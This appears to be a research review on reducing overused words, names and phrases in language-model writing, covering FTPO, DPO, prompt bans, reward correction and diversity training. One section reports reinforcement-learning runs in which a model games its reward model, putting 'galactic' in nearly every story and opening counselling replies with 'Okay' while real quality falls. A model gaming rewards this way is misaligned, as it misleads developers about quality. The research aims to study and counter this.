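GPT-5 scored writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition has more time to build up. Lexical diversity combines several measures of vocabulary variety, scaled so that the untrained model scores 100.

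DPO removed fewer of the patterns than FTPO and did more harm. With a list of 8,000 patterns, it cut the score for long stories by almost half and lexical diversity by about a quarter. FTPO had much smaller side effects. Its largest loss on a standard test of general knowledge was 3 percentage points, with the shortest list. It had no loss with the longest list, so the drop may be noise.

DPO's objective helps explain the damage. It rewards the model for widening the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens, and the model can do this by making both less likely, as long as "Elara" falls faster than "Nadia". The lost probability then goes to tokens that were neither chosen nor rejected. DPO also doesn't stop once the difference reaches a set size, so the tokens' logits kept moving away from their original values as training continued.

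The DPO runs in the table, however, used a β of only 0.1, which permits large changes. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns and a stricter β of 1, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. A developer who is content to remove three quarters of a habit could therefore use DPO with little harm, at least by these measures.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), however, found that preference training increased the variety of words and sentence structures in creative writing, though it reduced both in computer code. The training data may explain why the creative writing result differs from the Antislop result, since ordinary preference pairs compare whole answers, whereas the Antislop examples reject thousands of the model's overused words one at a time.

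Varied vocabulary can also coexist with predictable prose. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) followed two families of small models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. As measured by an outside model, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's in one family, and 24% to 25% less in the other. When the trained models judged stories, their preference for predictable writing hardly changed, but length and presentation order affected their judgments more. This is a reason to be cautious about using such a model to check whether style training has worked.

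FTPO's results also varied between models. It suppressed 89% of 1,000 patterns in Mistral Small but only 66% in Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model tended to become repetitive during training, so the researchers changed only its final layer.

### What Antislop left untested

Paech and colleagues used model judges to score quality, and they recommend that others repeat the work with human raters. The GPT-5 rubric covers spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. It should detect a model that has broken down, but it scores only one story at a time.

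The writing tests used only fiction, so they don't show whether FTPO could remove "load-bearing" from a programming assistant's vocabulary without making its explanations less precise. In a story, "Freya" works as well as "Elara", but a technical term may have no equally accurate alternative.

The published list of 2,000 patterns also leaves out sentence constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y". The filter eliminated that construction from Qwen3 4B's writing, but the researchers didn't show that FTPO could train a model to stop using it. Removing it through training would be harder than filtering it, because the construction can begin with an ordinary word such as "isn't", and a model that learned to avoid that word would lose many useful sentences.

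The most important open question is whether new tics replaced the ones that were removed. Antislop can search the filtered stories for new overused patterns and add them to the list, but the published settings prevent it from adding any after the first round. Some indirect evidence suggests that the trained Gemma model didn't simply acquire another set of machine habits. When the researchers grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, the trained model was closer to the humans than any other model they tested. But they compared how the patterns ranked, which doesn't show how often each one appeared.

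### What replaces a banned name

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measures substitution directly. The researchers generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models and compared ways of discouraging favourite names. They calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

chance = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the total number of characters, and the sum covers all names. This makes it possible to separate repetition of a model's old favourites, meaning names that made up at least 2% of its characters at the start, from repetition of other names. The averages below leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters:

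| Method | Old favourites | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Prompt banning the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Second model that reviews names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Running count that rejects common names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Banning the top 20 names made repetition of other names about five times as common. Gemma, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. Total repetition still fell by 78%, so the paper's conclusion that such lists merely displace the problem is too strong. A reader of many stories would probably notice the improvement, though some of the new names would seem odd. The share of English names found in official name records fell from 52% to 20%, and the share of German ones from 43% to 9%.

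Being given a list of names to avoid led Llama 3.3 70B to repeat names, which it had barely done before. It began naming characters far more often and settled on "Zorvath" and "Zephyrine", which it used 78 and 73 times. The chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

The study also included a Gemma model trained with FTPO, and reports that other names became common as the listed ones declined. Its most striking example is "Fitzwilliam", which appeared 51 times in a test where the prompt also banned the model's 20 most common names, so the count can't be attributed to FTPO alone. After training, the same model used its most common English sentence openings about half as often as before, but its most common Spanish opening just as often. FTPO's benefits may therefore extend more easily to other patterns in the same language than to patterns in another language.

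Keeping a running count of names worked best. The model first writes the story with blanks for names, then generates five sets of names and estimates how likely each set is. A program rejects any set containing a name given to 2% or more of the characters in the model's original stories or in the stories it has written so far. Most of the benefit came from asking for several sets, which cut repetition by 89% even without the count. The full procedure used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing.

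Even with this procedure, the models partly got around the measure, which counts "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. About 40% of the names produced this way had more than one part, compared with 3% to 5% normally. When the researchers compared only first names, the chance of a match was 1.0% instead of 0.4%, almost the same as for the reviewer model. Surnames therefore explain part of the procedure's apparent lead, but it still reduced repetition a great deal.

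Three people, including the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In comparisons with ordinary stories, they had a clear preference about which names were more natural eight times, and chose the names from the running count six of those times. They preferred the ordinary story for creativity in seven of ten comparisons. Both results could easily be chance.

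### Why "do not say X" can backfire

A prompt that tells a model to avoid a phrase also exposes the model to that phrase. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how mentioning a topic, even in an instruction to avoid it, can make a model more likely to bring it up.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested how often a small Qwen model used a word it had been told to avoid. The test used 2,500 prompts that had an obvious one-word answer, such as asking for the capital of France. Rana told the model not to use that word and collected 16 answers to each prompt. The model still used the word in 5% of answers when it had originally been less than 20% likely to give it, and in 44% when it had been at least 80% likely.

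Going by Rana's averages, the instruction still reduced the probability of the most likely words by about 56 percentage points. But it raised the average probability of the least likely words by about 0.7 points, because large increases on a few prompts outweighed small decreases on the rest. A user who copies a long list of other models' tics into a prompt may therefore introduce some that their own model hardly used.

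Priming doesn't explain most of the failures. The instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of them, and in the others it lowered the probability too little or not at all. The test was also harder than most style instructions, because a model has no good one-word substitute for "Paris" when naming the capital of France, but it can replace "delve" with "look" or "examine".

Instructions may also weaken as more text follows them. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a model's tendency towards a forbidden concept grew when longer or related text followed the instruction, while repetitive text helped the model suppress it. This could contribute to the complaints about long working sessions, though the study tested forbidden concepts, not writing style.

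Leaving the phrase out of the instruction doesn't guarantee success either. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a general request to avoid clichéd names produced no improvement, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of 20 models. In one test, the most common sentence opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8% of cases. Boggia, by contrast, greatly reduced the "not X, but Y" construction by describing it in one line. A model can recognise a construction from a description, but it may have no information about which names it has used in thousands of other stories.

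Developers can train models to follow such instructions better. *Suppressing Pink Elephants* used artificial conversations to teach a model to avoid whatever topic the user named. The same approach might work for phrases, and it would let each user choose which ones to avoid.

### New habits from writing rewards

Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find a habit that its reward model overvalues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on stories and on counselling replies. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers, using psychologists' judgements for the counselling.

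The rewards kept rising, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 for stories and from 3.69 to 3.37 out of 6 for counselling. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

The reward model didn't score the reasoning the model wrote before each story, but habits appeared there too. The share of this reasoning that named the prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1% to 59%. A developer who checks only the finished answers could miss such changes.

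To stop the decline, Baldo and colleagues had another language model, GLM 5.2, look for bad habits during training. Every five steps, it read 32 answers, two to each of 16 prompts, and listed any faults that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. A smaller model then checked every new answer for the listed faults, and each one it found lowered the answer's reward by 0.5 points. A fault stayed on the list until it stopped appearing.

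This helps because a tic can be hard to spot in a single answer. A habit present in 5% of answers would appear at least twice in a sample of 32 about half the time, and the system gets a new sample every five steps. But a habit has to spread before the system can detect it. Even with the system running, "Okay" as an opening became more common at first, and declined only after a penalty for such openings was added to the list.

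With the changing penalties, the final story score was 60.5 instead of 54.8, and the counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. On average, counselling replies contained fewer than two of the 20 faults found in that task, compared with more than four under ordinary training. The largest improvement was on a measure of natural, unformulaic language, which suggests that removing the faults did more than satisfy the penalty list.

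However, all these scores came from model judges. For the stories, GLM 5.2 both identified the faults and judged the results, so it may have rewarded the removal of features it was simply biased against. The counselling result is more reliable because two other model judges also found an improvement.

The researchers also tried longer conversations, letting the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient so that the reward model had access to earlier replies and might penalise repetition. Without the changing penalties, quality still rose and then fell.

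The kind of reward model can also affect which habits a model learns. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports how much of a model's average answer consisted of explanations and praise of its own work. The share was 10% in a version trained on example answers alone, 22% in one model trained on simple numerical scores, and 4% in a model trained with a reward model that writes out its assessment. The numerical reward therefore seems to have encouraged the habit, and the written assessment seems to have discouraged it.

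### Correcting the reward model

A developer could instead retrain the reward model to stop favouring the fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this by altering preference pairs in which neither answer originally showed the fault. Training on the altered pairs reduced the average gap between how often reward models and people chose answers with one of five faults, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed, even though the models became worse at judging flattery and lists.

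Baldo and colleagues trained a language model for counselling with a corrected reward model. To correct the reward model, they retrained it on about 30,000 existing examples and about 15,000 new pairs in which the better answer had none of the faults they had found and the worse answer had at least one. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary comparisons (78.6% versus 78.5%).

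Language-model training then failed in much the same way. The reward rose, but the benchmark score eventually fell. Some faults were new. For example, the model gave very short farewells, such as "Night.", and called the user's own insight "really useful". The curt replies may be an overcorrection, since many of the original faults involved saying too much.

Although Baldo and colleagues describe the new faults as mostly different from the old ones, several are close matches, such as asking multiple questions at once, repeating the user's words before a question and explaining why a technique works. So some old habits remained after the correction, and new ones appeared. The experiment is good evidence that one round of corrective data isn't enough, but it can't show how many would be.

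### Training for variety

Training can also reward variety without naming particular habits. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how developers choose preference pairs. The method picks a good but rare answer from a pool as the winner and a poor but common one as the loser. Stories became 74.6% more diverse, and the trained model won about as many quality comparisons as models trained in the standard way. A developer who already uses direct preference optimization (DPO) could adopt the method with little extra work, but would need a measure of rarity that detects the habits people dislike.

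In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) used reinforcement learning to vary genre, style, tone and names. They first trained two small models on fiction, then rewarded diversity within groups of stories written for the same prompt. A story earned the diversity reward only if it met a minimum standard of quality. They also limited how much a story could gain by mentioning many names, and penalised changes in length. On average, diversity measures were more than 9% higher than with other methods.

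These precautions are sensible, but the reward still covers only one prompt at a time. If "Elara" appears in one of the six stories written for each prompt, the name is not penalised for repetition, even though it appears in a sixth of all the model's stories. The reward also favours equal numbers of each genre, which could push a model towards comedy or romance when the prompt clearly calls for horror.

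Most models probably have enough vocabulary to be more varied. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Every model used thousands of different rhyming words, yet each put "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other frequent words differed sharply between model families. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. A developer could therefore encourage words a model already uses, but a list of overused words built for one family would miss many of another's habits.

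Human judgements of this kind of training are still limited. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught models to insert passages that resemble the freer writing of a base model. Annotators found the results more creative than the original models' writing in 70.3% of cases. This is encouraging for individual stories, but it doesn't show whether new habits recur across the inserted passages.

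### The missing experiment

None of these experiments begins with users' complaints and follows the same users after training. A better test would start with one set of complaints about one model, covering undeserved praise and dense prose as well as overused phrases. Researchers would turn the complaints into example answers, preference pairs, a rubric and a style instruction, then compare supervised fine-tuning, DPO, FTPO, reinforcement learning with changing penalties, and the instruction alone. They would also include an unchanged model for comparison, because people may tire of any model over time.

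Each participant would use one version of the model for several weeks of ordinary work, without knowing which. They would rate some answers immediately and report each week what had begun to annoy them. Experts would have to check a sample of the model's advice for errors and undeserved agreement, since users may not notice either.

If half the users of the unchanged model found its style annoying and training reduced that share to 40%, researchers would need about 400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Six versions would require about 2,400 people, and more if many dropped out.

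Researchers would also have to search for new tics, since the original list wouldn't include them. Among tens of thousands of words and phrases, some would become more common by chance. The researchers could find candidates in half of the new texts, check them in the other half, and ask readers which ones they had noticed. They should also train each version several times, because one run might produce a model that overuses "galactic" and the next a model that overuses a different word. OpenAI and Meta already test new models on live users, so they could run the reader part of this experiment by extending such a test from days to weeks.
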